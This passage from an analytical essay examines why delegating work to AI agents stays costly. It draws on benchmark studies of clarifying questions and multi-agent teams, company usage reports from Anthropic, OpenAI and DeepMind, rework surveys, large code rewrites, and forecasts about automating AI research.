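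Sixty percent isn't much better than guessing. Tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score at least that well about one time in 25, and the best of several such attempts would do so more often. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two models scored near chance and one below it. The low score could also be luck, but the results show no sign of the steady improvement that models have shown on other tests.

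The ten advances in mathematics that OpenAI announced before the October papers came from an internal version of Astra, but a later model in the same family couldn't reliably tell which of two safety proposals experts would prefer. We would expect this if difficulty and illegibility are separate obstacles and training mostly improves what a test can check.

But agreeing with experts doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because the labels record only which proposal experts preferred, not which would have led to more useful research. The human estimate implies that people would disagree with the labels on about 21 of the 92 pairs. Reviewers of finished papers are inconsistent too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, and the second would have rejected about half the papers the first accepted.

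So a model that departs from the labels may sometimes be right. It is less plausible that a model scoring near 50 percent has good judgement that experts fail to recognise, because its choices would then have to be both good and almost unrelated to theirs. Researchers could test this by having agents carry out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results. That would have been far too expensive a few years ago, but it may now be affordable for projects that consist mostly of running code. Someone would still have to judge which result was more useful.

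### Is the work most worth delegating the hardest to check?

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) argues that the research tasks most worth giving to AI are also the hardest to verify, and that better models won't remove this "verification asymmetry" because it comes from delegation itself.

To check an analysis written by an agent, a reviewer has to work out what it should do, follow each step, and decide whether any departure from what was expected is harmless or a mistake. According to Feng and Liu, the time this takes grows with both the length of the analysis and the depth of its reasoning, since a reviewer who skips a layer can miss an error that affects everything after it. People who do the analysis themselves learn what it should do and how each step works as they go. In Feng and Liu's view, a researcher who delegates therefore does nearly as much thinking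 as before, and will be tempted to skim when tired or short of time.

The mathematical cases show that deep, valuable research isn't always hard to check. Few documents contain deeper reasoning than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet the Lean community certified 17 million lines of it in a day. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so no one has to reconstruct the idea. The reader's work then depends on the length of the statement and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Solving a famous problem was also about as worthwhile a task as anyone could delegate.

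Feng and Liu also expect agents to be least reliable on novel tasks, which take most of the human effort in Liang's novelty-bottleneck model. The October papers are evidence against this for questions that a proof can settle.

The databases built by Zheng and colleagues' agents fit the argument better. Their speed was measured automatically, but it took people to notice that one had a data race. Matthew Schwartz's physics calculation partly fits it. Schwartz needed hours to find one wrong formula. *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* argues from this case that supervision is the bottleneck, and that stronger models will only widen the range of problems a supervised agent can attempt. Schwartz suspected one logarithmic term because he had calculated similar ones by hand for years.

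Even so, Schwartz estimated that the project had saved him months, and experts graded GDPval tasks in far less time than the tasks took to complete. Checking took a lot of time in both cases, but much less than we would expect from Feng and Liu's argument.

The human reviewers could reject the open-ended papers with confidence because one serious flaw is enough to justify rejection. To accept a paper, a reviewer has to be satisfied with every important step. As agents stop making obvious mistakes, review may therefore take longer for a while, and the savings from better research will be smaller than they look.

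Those reviewers had also spent months doing the research behind the original papers, so they knew from experience which datasets and experiments would be convincing. Few people who delegate research will have that advantage. Kirgis and colleagues say that this kind of grading takes days, but someone who hands an agent a question because they haven't had time to study it would have to acquire some of the reviewers' knowledge before they could judge the answer.

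## Usage records, surveys and reports from workplaces

Usage records cover far more people and much more routine work than case studies, which come from people who thought a project was worth writing about. Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed records in its Economic Index, a series of reports that sort samples of conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* explains the two basic types of use: automation, in which the user hands over a whole task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and augmentation, in which the user and Claude work through the task together.

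Use of the Claude.ai website hasn't shifted steadily towards automation as models improved. In August 2025, 49 percent of conversations were automation and 47 percent were augmentation. By November augmentation was ahead again at 52 percent, and PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* gives 53 percent for February 2026.

But delegation may simply have moved elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), coding tasks kept moving from the website to more automated workflows. Suppose users fully delegate 48 of every 100 tasks on the website. If 10 of those 48 move to a coding agent, the website's share falls to 38 out of 90, or 42 percent, even though users delegate as much as before.

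The two labels also don't cover what happens after the conversation. Someone who gets a report from a single prompt and then spends two hours fixing it in a word processor counts as having delegated the whole task. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) says the company had been unable to see what happened outside users' sessions, which is partly why it started a user survey in April.

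### Approving, watching and interrupting

Coding agents leave better records of supervision. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user switches this off. Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use it, reprinted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Notes on the study by jc-aiwiki give the main figures:

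| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Let Claude act without approval | 20% of sessions | over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt Claude while it is working | 5% of turns | about 9% of turns |

Experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt more often. They seem to have stopped checking every action and started watching for trouble. In the terms of Demirer and colleagues' theory, they let the agent work in longer chains but don't always wait until the end of a chain to check its work.

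Users' reasons for interrupting resemble the sources of illegibility described earlier. On complex tasks, they most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 5 percent of interruptions came from users changing their requirements partway through. When Claude stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of its stops), while 13 percent of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. A longer brief might have prevented some of these exchanges, but users can't always choose between approaches they don't yet know about.

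Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models probably explain part of this, though the staff and the software were improving too.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout the study. Only the longest turns changed much, with the 99.9th percentile growing from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, so Anthropic suspects that existing models could handle more independence than people give them.

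That may be right, but it rests on a loose comparison. Anthropic compared these times with METR's time horizon of about five hours, but acknowledged that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, so an agent might do that much work in a 45-minute turn. The horizon is also set at a 50 percent chance of success, and few people would leave an agent alone at those odds if its work was difficult to check.

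Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people and found that success depended on how well users understood the problem rather than on formal training in coding. We would expect this if most of the effort goes into writing the brief and judging the result.

Users with more experience of Claude also attempt higher-value tasks and succeed about 10 percent more often. They may have learned to write better prompts, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it. Suppose half of new users succeed 50 percent of the time and the other half 70 percent. If half of the less successful group quits, the average success rate among the remaining users rises from 60 to 63 percent, even though no one's prompts have improved.

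### The tasks people keep

Usage records also leave out every task that people decided to do themselves. Someone who expects a half-hour job to take an hour to explain will do the job instead, and it won't appear in Anthropic's data. The most illegible work is therefore probably the most under-represented.

In Anthropic's January 2026 report, Claude's success rate fell as tasks took people longer, much as it does in formal tests. For requests that businesses sent through their own software, it fell to 50 percent on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. For conversations on the website, it reached 50 percent at roughly 19 hours. Website users can break a job into parts, correct Claude as they go, and choose jobs they expect to work, which may help explain the difference. Neither figure is a time horizon in METR's sense, especially because Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded.

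People's choice of which tasks to delegate can also hide progress. Suppose they delegate only tasks with at least a 60 percent chance of success. When a better model raises a task's chance from 40 to 60 percent, people start delegating it, which lowers the average success rate. The range of tasks people attempt might therefore be a better sign of falling illegibility costs than the success rate.

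That range has been growing quickly. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. Some of the results may have been unusable.

Anthropic estimated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US productivity growth. It lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after accounting for tasks that Claude fails.

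### What AI companies report about their own work

AI companies should have lower illegibility costs than most employers because their staff understand the models, much of their work is code, and they can build their systems around AI agents. They also have an interest in showing that AI speeds up their research, since such evidence helps them sell AI and raise money, and may strengthen their case for the regulations they prefer.

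*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that AI wrote 91.3 percent of Google DeepMind's code changes as of September, but only 11.9 percent of merge requests were fully autonomous. People had to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite important parts in the other 88.1 percent.

"Fully autonomous" here means fewer than three rounds of human instruction. A change that took four one-line messages therefore falls into the same group as one that an engineer half rewrote. The 88 percent figure measures how often people had to help, but they could have spent anywhere from a few minutes to several days helping.

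In the same October report, DeepMind said that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He didn't claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

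Both statements can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI might be doing a lot of work just to keep progress steady. But Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of four product launches in five weeks, and the October report at least included numbers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

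A later OpenAI report measures the share of tasks that agents finished without intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that share rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that take four to eight. OpenAI cautions that its researchers were delegating a different mix of tasks by October, so they may have become better at choosing what to hand over. The researchers it interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop".

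Success rates also vary widely around the average. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. A person can describe a failing training run fairly easily. Serving code has to be fast and fit into a large live system, so it may involve more unwritten requirements, although it may just be harder.

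One of OpenAI's observations suggests that AI can reduce the time and effort that hand-offs between people take, contrary to what Demirer and colleagues assumed. In 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal help channel also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. A researcher who asks an agent doesn't have to wait for a colleague or interrupt one.

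Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and published the results as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). They used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20 percent of it. In interviews, engineers said they tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring.

That result is less precise than it sounds. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff how much of their work they expected to be able to delegate in a year, and offered answers in bands 20 percentage points wide. If the question about current work used the same bands, as the published result suggests, someone who could delegate nothing would have given the same answer as someone who could delegate a fifth of their job.

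By a different measure that Anthropic has since devised, Claude led an estimated 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, weighted by human working time, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Yet many staff may already have thought in August 2025 that they could delegate up to a fifth of their work. The amount of delegation a company reports evidently depends a lot on how it defines delegation.

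| Company | What it counts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Merge requests with fewer than three rounds of instruction | 11.9% |
| OpenAI | Delegated 2–4 hour tasks finished without intervention | 46% |
| OpenAI | Delegated 4–8 hour tasks finished without intervention | 35% |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude led | 26% |

OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they leave out everything its researchers kept for themselves.

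Review seems to be the largest remaining obstacle at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more. Anthropic describes this as Amdahl's law, the computing rule that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. For example, if a change takes three days to write and one to review, and AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the total falls from 4 days to 1.3. If the AI's code also takes twice as long to review, the total is 2.3 days, which is 1.7 times as fast as before.

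METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only good look outsiders have had inside an AI company. It estimated that Anthropic's improvement on clearly defined benchmark tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but this wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Faster improvement on clearly defined tasks may not extend to vaguer research goals.

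### Surveys of rework and "workslop"

A person using AI can also pass the illegibility cost to whoever receives the output. In *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025, researchers from BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40 percent said they had received workslop in the past month. Recipients estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each incident.

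The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. Averaged over all 10,000 employees, that is about $76 a month each, a little over 1 percent of a $6,000 monthly salary. Many companies would accept that cost in return for even a modest gain elsewhere.

Recipients also had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and some may have blamed AI for a colleague's carelessness. The survey includes no comparison with the time people spend dealing with bad work by humans. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it stands to gain if they think their staff use AI badly.

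In January 2026 Workday, a company that sells personnel and finance software, published a survey on rework that covered 3,200 AI users at large organisations. Most reported saving between one and seven hours a week, but nearly 40 percent of the saved time went on correcting, rewriting and checking the output. Someone who saved five hours would have kept about three. Workday, which sells an alternative to generic AI tools, blames those tools for much of the loss.

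Programmers report similar trouble. According to the investor Tunguz, who cites Stack Overflow's developer survey, 66 percent complained of code that is "almost right, but not quite" and 45 percent said debugging AI code took more time than writing it themselves. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has lost much of its traffic to AI. A programmer could also truthfully agree with either complaint after one bad afternoon of debugging, while still saving time over the year.

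People give more optimistic answers in surveys about what AI could do than in surveys about what it wastes. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes Anthropic's survey of roughly 9,700 users. The headline slightly overstates the article's numbers. About 33 percent of users said AI could handle 30 to 60 percent of their tasks, 14 percent said 60 to 90 percent, and 4 percent said all of them. So about half of users chose 30 percent or more, and the share who meant half or more must be smaller. The respondents were also all Claude users, and "could handle" may include work they would have to check carefully.

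Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. These estimates are hard to take at face value, because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

It is better to ask about value, though, because AI changes which tasks people bother to do. Anthropic's staff said that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including small tools and minor fixes. An engineer might finish twice as many tasks without doubling the value of the work if nobody would have paid for the extra ones.

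### Two very large rewrites

Some of the largest jobs people have delegated to AI are rewrites of existing programs. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving about 535,000 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

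Nobody could have supervised this by reading everything. A person working 12 hours a day would have had to read nearly 70 lines a minute just to finish the old code once. The engineer must have relied mainly on automatic checks.

A rewrite suits such checks because an agent that isn't sure what the new program should do with some input can run the old one and see. The old code also handles special cases that nobody documented, like the compatibility problem that one developer in METR's trial found hard to explain to the AI. An agent can copy the code for such a case without knowing why it's there.

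Bun's tests are written in JavaScript and TypeScript and run the finished program from outside, so most of them should work whatever language the program is written in. The Rust compiler also rejects code with many kinds of memory error. Bun's users had been complaining and asking for changes for years, so the code already reflected most of the preferences that people form only when they see a draft.

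GitHub took a similar approach to rebuilding the software that runs its Copilot agent. Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work. The engineer estimated the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

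If that team had been five people costing $200,000 a year each, it would have cost $1 million to $2 million. There would still be a saving even if the figures were greatly exaggerated. But the $120,000 doesn't include the engineer's salary or the time of the people who helped.

Even with a brief this complete, people had to decide whether a rewrite was worth the risk, which language to use and when the result was safe to release. They also had to decide which of the old program's oddities were faults, because an agent told to reproduce its behaviour will reproduce its bugs. Tests would reveal little about whether the new code was pleasant to maintain, and METR's maintainers rejected many changes on that ground even though they had passed their tests. Tests could also miss a data race like the one in Zheng and colleagues' database. The people who maintain the program then have to learn hundreds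 of thousands of lines that none of them wrote.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that agents and developers at Google also completed a complex code migration together, six times as fast as was possible a year earlier. But engineers rarely publish accounts of rewrites they abandoned. Anthropic owns Bun, and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies also had a reason to publicise a success. The two rewrites show that one person can supervise a huge job if the old program already specifies it, but they are much weaker evidence about building a new product.

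### Agreement and conflict with the trials

The findings from usage records and controlled studies match most closely on review. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents, and Anthropic had the same problem. The workslop survey suggests a similar problem with reports and slides, although it measured only what recipients remembered.

In several trials, novices gained the most from AI, while in Anthropic's records, the people who understand the problem and know the tool do best. These findings are compatible because the trials measured improvement and the records measure success. If AI raises a novice's success rate from 30 to 60 percent and an expert's from 80 to 90, the novice gains more but the expert still succeeds more often. Learning to supervise AI may also take longer than most trials last. METR saw no improvement during developers' first 50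 hours with Cursor, whereas Claude Code users were still changing their habits after hundreds of sessions.

The evidence conflicts most on how much faster people work with AI. METR's follow-up trial implies that they worked 1.04 to 1.22 times as fast, whereas respondents to METR's survey put the figure at 2 times for March 2026.

Overestimation could explain a lot of this. Developers in the first trial overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's answers by 1.5 gives about 0.9 for March 2025, close to the slowdown METR measured around then, and 1.3 for March 2026. This is only a rough check, because the survey asked different people about value rather than speed. But if people exaggerate by the same proportion every year, the rise in the unadjusted answers from 1.3 to 2 would still reflect a real gain of about 50 percent in a year.

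The trials probably err in the other direction, because developers held back some of the jobs where AI helps most. No engineer would agree to random assignment if it might mean rewriting half a million lines without AI, so jobs like the Bun port will appear only in company reports, where nobody has measured how long the work would have taken without AI.

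## Attempts to lower the cost, and forecasts of whether it will last

Developers have tried to lower illegibility costs by getting agents to ask questions, giving them memory, rewriting the work in clearer terms, and handing whole projects to teams of AI agents. People who expect AI to soon take over most jobs assume that either some of these remedies will work or better models will make them unnecessary.

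### Agents that ask questions

Answering an agent's questions is usually easier than writing a complete brief, because the person doesn't have to foresee everything the agent will need. But the agent has to detect that information is missing before it can ask.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks with complete instructions and on versions in which the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. For example, one task asked for the number of lines in a file. The vague version asked for a suitable summary, and another version named the file without saying what to produce. The study tested five models in four harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools, totaling 20,160 runs.

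Nobody replied when an agent asked a question. To estimate how much replies would have helped, the researchers assumed that every run in which an agent asked a question would, with a reply, have gone as well as that agent's runs with complete instructions.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
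| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates stay low because agents asked a question in only about one in seven runs with incomplete instructions. Agents in one harness asked in 26.6 percent of runs, and those in the other three asked in 8.5 to 10.7 percent. The choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model, so developers could probably get agents to ask more often without waiting for better models.

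The most worrying case is when instructions leave out constraints. Agents finished the task as often as they did with complete instructions, but in 95 percent of runs they broke an unstated rule, such as a ban on opening certain protected files. A reviewer who looked only at the result would miss these violations. A human contractor might also have broken some of these unstated rules.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks with missing details and let them question a simulated user, a second model that knew those details. On 100 tasks that involved using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on all the original versions and on 47 percent of the incomplete ones. When it could ask questions, it succeeded on 78 percent of the incomplete versions. GPT-5.2 went from 42 to 74 percent. Asking questions therefore recovered a little over half of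 the successes lost to the missing details. The design exaggerates the loss, because Pu and colleagues chose half of the incomplete tasks from those that agents had always failed in trial runs.

Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out. A phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, whereas an obvious gap might prompt a question. The AM-Bench estimates show the same pattern for goals. Agents did worse with a missing goal than with a vague one, but they would have done better with the missing goal if someone had answered their questions. A client who hasn't decided what they want may do better to leave the goal out than to state it vaguely, as long as they are available to answer questions.

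Each question also interrupts someone. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts and its average score rose by 25.6 points. When they told it the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points. If each question takes five minutes of the user's time, the extra 142 questions add less than two and a half minutes per attempt and raise the score by nearly 9 points. That is worthwhile on a task that would take a person several hours, but probably not on a ten-minute one.

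Users can't answer every question. Someone reporting a software bug can usually say which error message appeared, but not what state the program's cache manager was in. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed details from bug reports, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. Asking more questions often failed to improve results or made them worse. The researchers trained a small model to ask only relevant questions that users could answer. Its questions helped the agent about as much as GPT-5's did, with an average of 3.0 per bug instead of 5.1. Training can also make agents more likely to ask. The agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions.

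Unlike a simulated user, a person often can't answer clarifying questions at the start. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent. They looked at 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after reading the agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information that the first lacked, such as the years to cover, a precise technical term or the criteria for a comparison. The researchers had probably just forgotten to mention some of this. They may have worked out the rest only by reading the agent's answer, in which case a clarifying question at the start would not have helped.

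Wen and colleagues then removed details like these from benchmark questions. The agents seldom asked for the missing details and instead filled the gaps with assumptions from their training. Their reports met the original request less well, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before. A reviewer who checked the sources could therefore easily approve a well-supported report that answered the wrong question.

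### Memory and learning on the job

Memory is meant to spare people from explaining the same thing twice. The simplest kind is a file of notes. Zheng and colleagues' database-building agents kept a record of the current design, the latest results, and the ideas that had failed, with the evidence against each. Notes like these should stop an agent from undoing earlier improvements, which Claude Code did when working for Patel. But one of the databases still lost users' updates, because the researchers had failed to spell out some guarantees and a record of past designs couldn't supply them.

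Another approach is to let the agent read everything at once, since current models can take in very long documents. But an agent that has the relevant facts may still not act on them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a fully booked clinic in which agents had to find appointments for urgent patients. In some versions, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. Claude Opus 5's agents failed to book some of these patients in time, and in 57 percent of those failures the agent responsible had every relevant fact when it last acted.

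A company could also record its staff's messages, meetings and screens, then give the recordings to an agent or train a model on them. The recordings would capture many facts that nobody had thought to write down, and some of the knowledge that staff hold collectively. They would probably capture decisions better than the reasons for them. Staff who distrust the project might keep what they know out of the recordings, as Garicano's work on messy jobs would suggest.

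Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still doubts that today's models can learn a job properly. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but can't work as his video editor.

A direct test would compare how well an agent does a job in its first week and six months later, with and without notes. An editor's judgement is probably part skill, which takes practice, and part facts about the audience that somebody could write down. If it is mostly facts, notes could give a model most of that judgement.

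### Making the work legible

The clinic experiment suggests that a few written rules can sometimes replace a lot of experience. Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents tended to offer an alternative, such as a place on a waiting list. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent three instructions:

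- offer urgent patients nothing except a same-day visit
- act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller
- make the booking before the call ends.

The share of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient also rebooked, rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5. The gains came from a remedy the researchers wrote out after studying the failures, not from anything the models learned on the job.

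The first rule also shows that a written standard can leave out necessary exceptions. A real clinic should send some patients straight to an emergency department, but the researchers had designed their scenarios to discourage this. An exception for emergencies would be easy to add, but someone would have to think of it and of any others the rule needed.

The main burden is the time experts spend writing the standards. If a standard takes 40 hours to write, roughly what each FrontierCode task took, and saves 20 minutes per review, it takes 120 reviews to make up the time. An insurer with thousands of similar claims would get there quickly, but a scientist with one unusual experiment never would.

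Zheng and colleagues propose building a library of formal specifications for databases, so that designers don't have to write each specification from scratch. A designer would choose the operations, such as reading or deleting a record, and say what users should see when several act at once. An agent would assemble the specification from the library, and a program would check that the code obeys it in every possible order of events. This suits databases because nearly all of them use the same few operations, with agreed meanings. Few professions have such a precise vocabulary. A consultant and a client, for example, can easily disagree about what makes a report thorough. Zheng and colleagues also warn that a specification drafted by a language model may not capture what the designer meant.

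Splitting a project into modules makes each piece easier to specify and test. But some requirements apply only to the finished project, and workers who are each responsible for one piece can overlook them.

### Firms and teams made up only of AI

Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a company with no human hand-offs. It assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can. Google could copy its best engineer a million times with the tacit knowledge intact, so nobody would have to put that knowledge into words. Copies of an AI chief executive would replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, and a central model would absorb what each copy learned. Patel expects almost no miscommunication, because the copies would exchange their internal states directly instead of describing them. He gives a 25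 percent chance that such firms would work roughly like this.

Copying an AI would solve Polanyi's problem, because a copy has the original's skills whether or not anyone can explain them. But the first AI engineer still has to acquire those skills, so the difficulty of learning on the job remains.

The shareholders also remain outside the firm. Patel notes that the AIs running it would know everything while the shareholders would know as little as they do now, making it harder for them to ensure that the firm served their interests. Their effort to do so is part of the cost b, which Pasquato's all-or-nothing result leaves out.

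Today's AI teams are much less unified than Patel's firm. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both targets on those patients, and the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

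The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to weigh popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. The gap therefore didn't shrink consistently as models improved.

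On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they knew about it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on that task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, helped more. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work also helped somewhat, and doing both worked most reliably.

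The safety target was fully legible, because the original brief stated it as a number. It got lost when the manager divided the work into eight smaller briefs, none of which covered the whole program. An AI company would still have to write briefs for its own agents, and those briefs could omit things just as human-written ones do. The remedies take very little human time, though, and a company could make them part of its standard set-up.

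Paliskara and colleagues studied teams in which each agent works for a different person. In one simulation, researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs that was too small for everyone. A single Opus 5 agent serving all of them achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while a team with one agent per researcher achieved 30 percent. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

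In another simulation, agents placed a group order or booking together. One user had a particular request, and the agent that placed the order had nearly always received a message about it. But in a third to a half of cases, the agent checked out before the message had reached its context. The researchers repeated the runs in which Opus 5 had ignored the request. With software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of these runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent without it.

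These results partly support Patel, because one agent with all the information usually did better than several with part of it each. But he also wants thousands of copies, and identical copies can interfere with each other. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents with the same information had to divide eight jobs among themselves. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6 on average. When each agent also received a different number, they completed 7.25, presumably because the numbers gave them a reason to choose different jobs. When all nine received the same number, they completed 5.12.

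Even so, teams of AI agents have completed some very large projects. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used many agents working together to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The final proof has to be correct, so an agent that neglected its part would waste computing time but couldn't spoil the result unnoticed. Errors in the sepsis program could go unnoticed unless an agent chose to test it.

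### Patel's forecast

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel was persuaded mainly by AI's progress in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so proving a long list of conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure that. He therefore thinks that trying ideas with enormous persistence will be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

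Patel's argument depends on AI research being legible enough to automate first, and on the resulting models then being able to learn less legible jobs, such as video editing.

Cindy Wu objected to the first of these steps, arguing that most of the work of building advanced AI lies in turning fuzzy concepts into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study he ran with a Princeton student, which found that from 2019 to 2026, better data improved the first stage of training more than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because AI researchers got better at filtering it and generating synthetic text, which took no expertise in other fields.

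That is a good answer for the first stage of training, but it is less convincing for later stages, where developers want models to do professional work well. Experienced professionals had to write and grade GDPval's tasks, for example. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were also doing AI research, and they did badly because nothing they could measure showed which experiments were worth running. Patel could reply that an AI company needs better models rather than good papers.

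The second step is harder to test in advance. Patel expects it to work because general methods spread to new uses. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. But his own example of the video editor shows that AI that can solve very hard legible problems can't yet learn an ordinary job.

### Erdil's forecast

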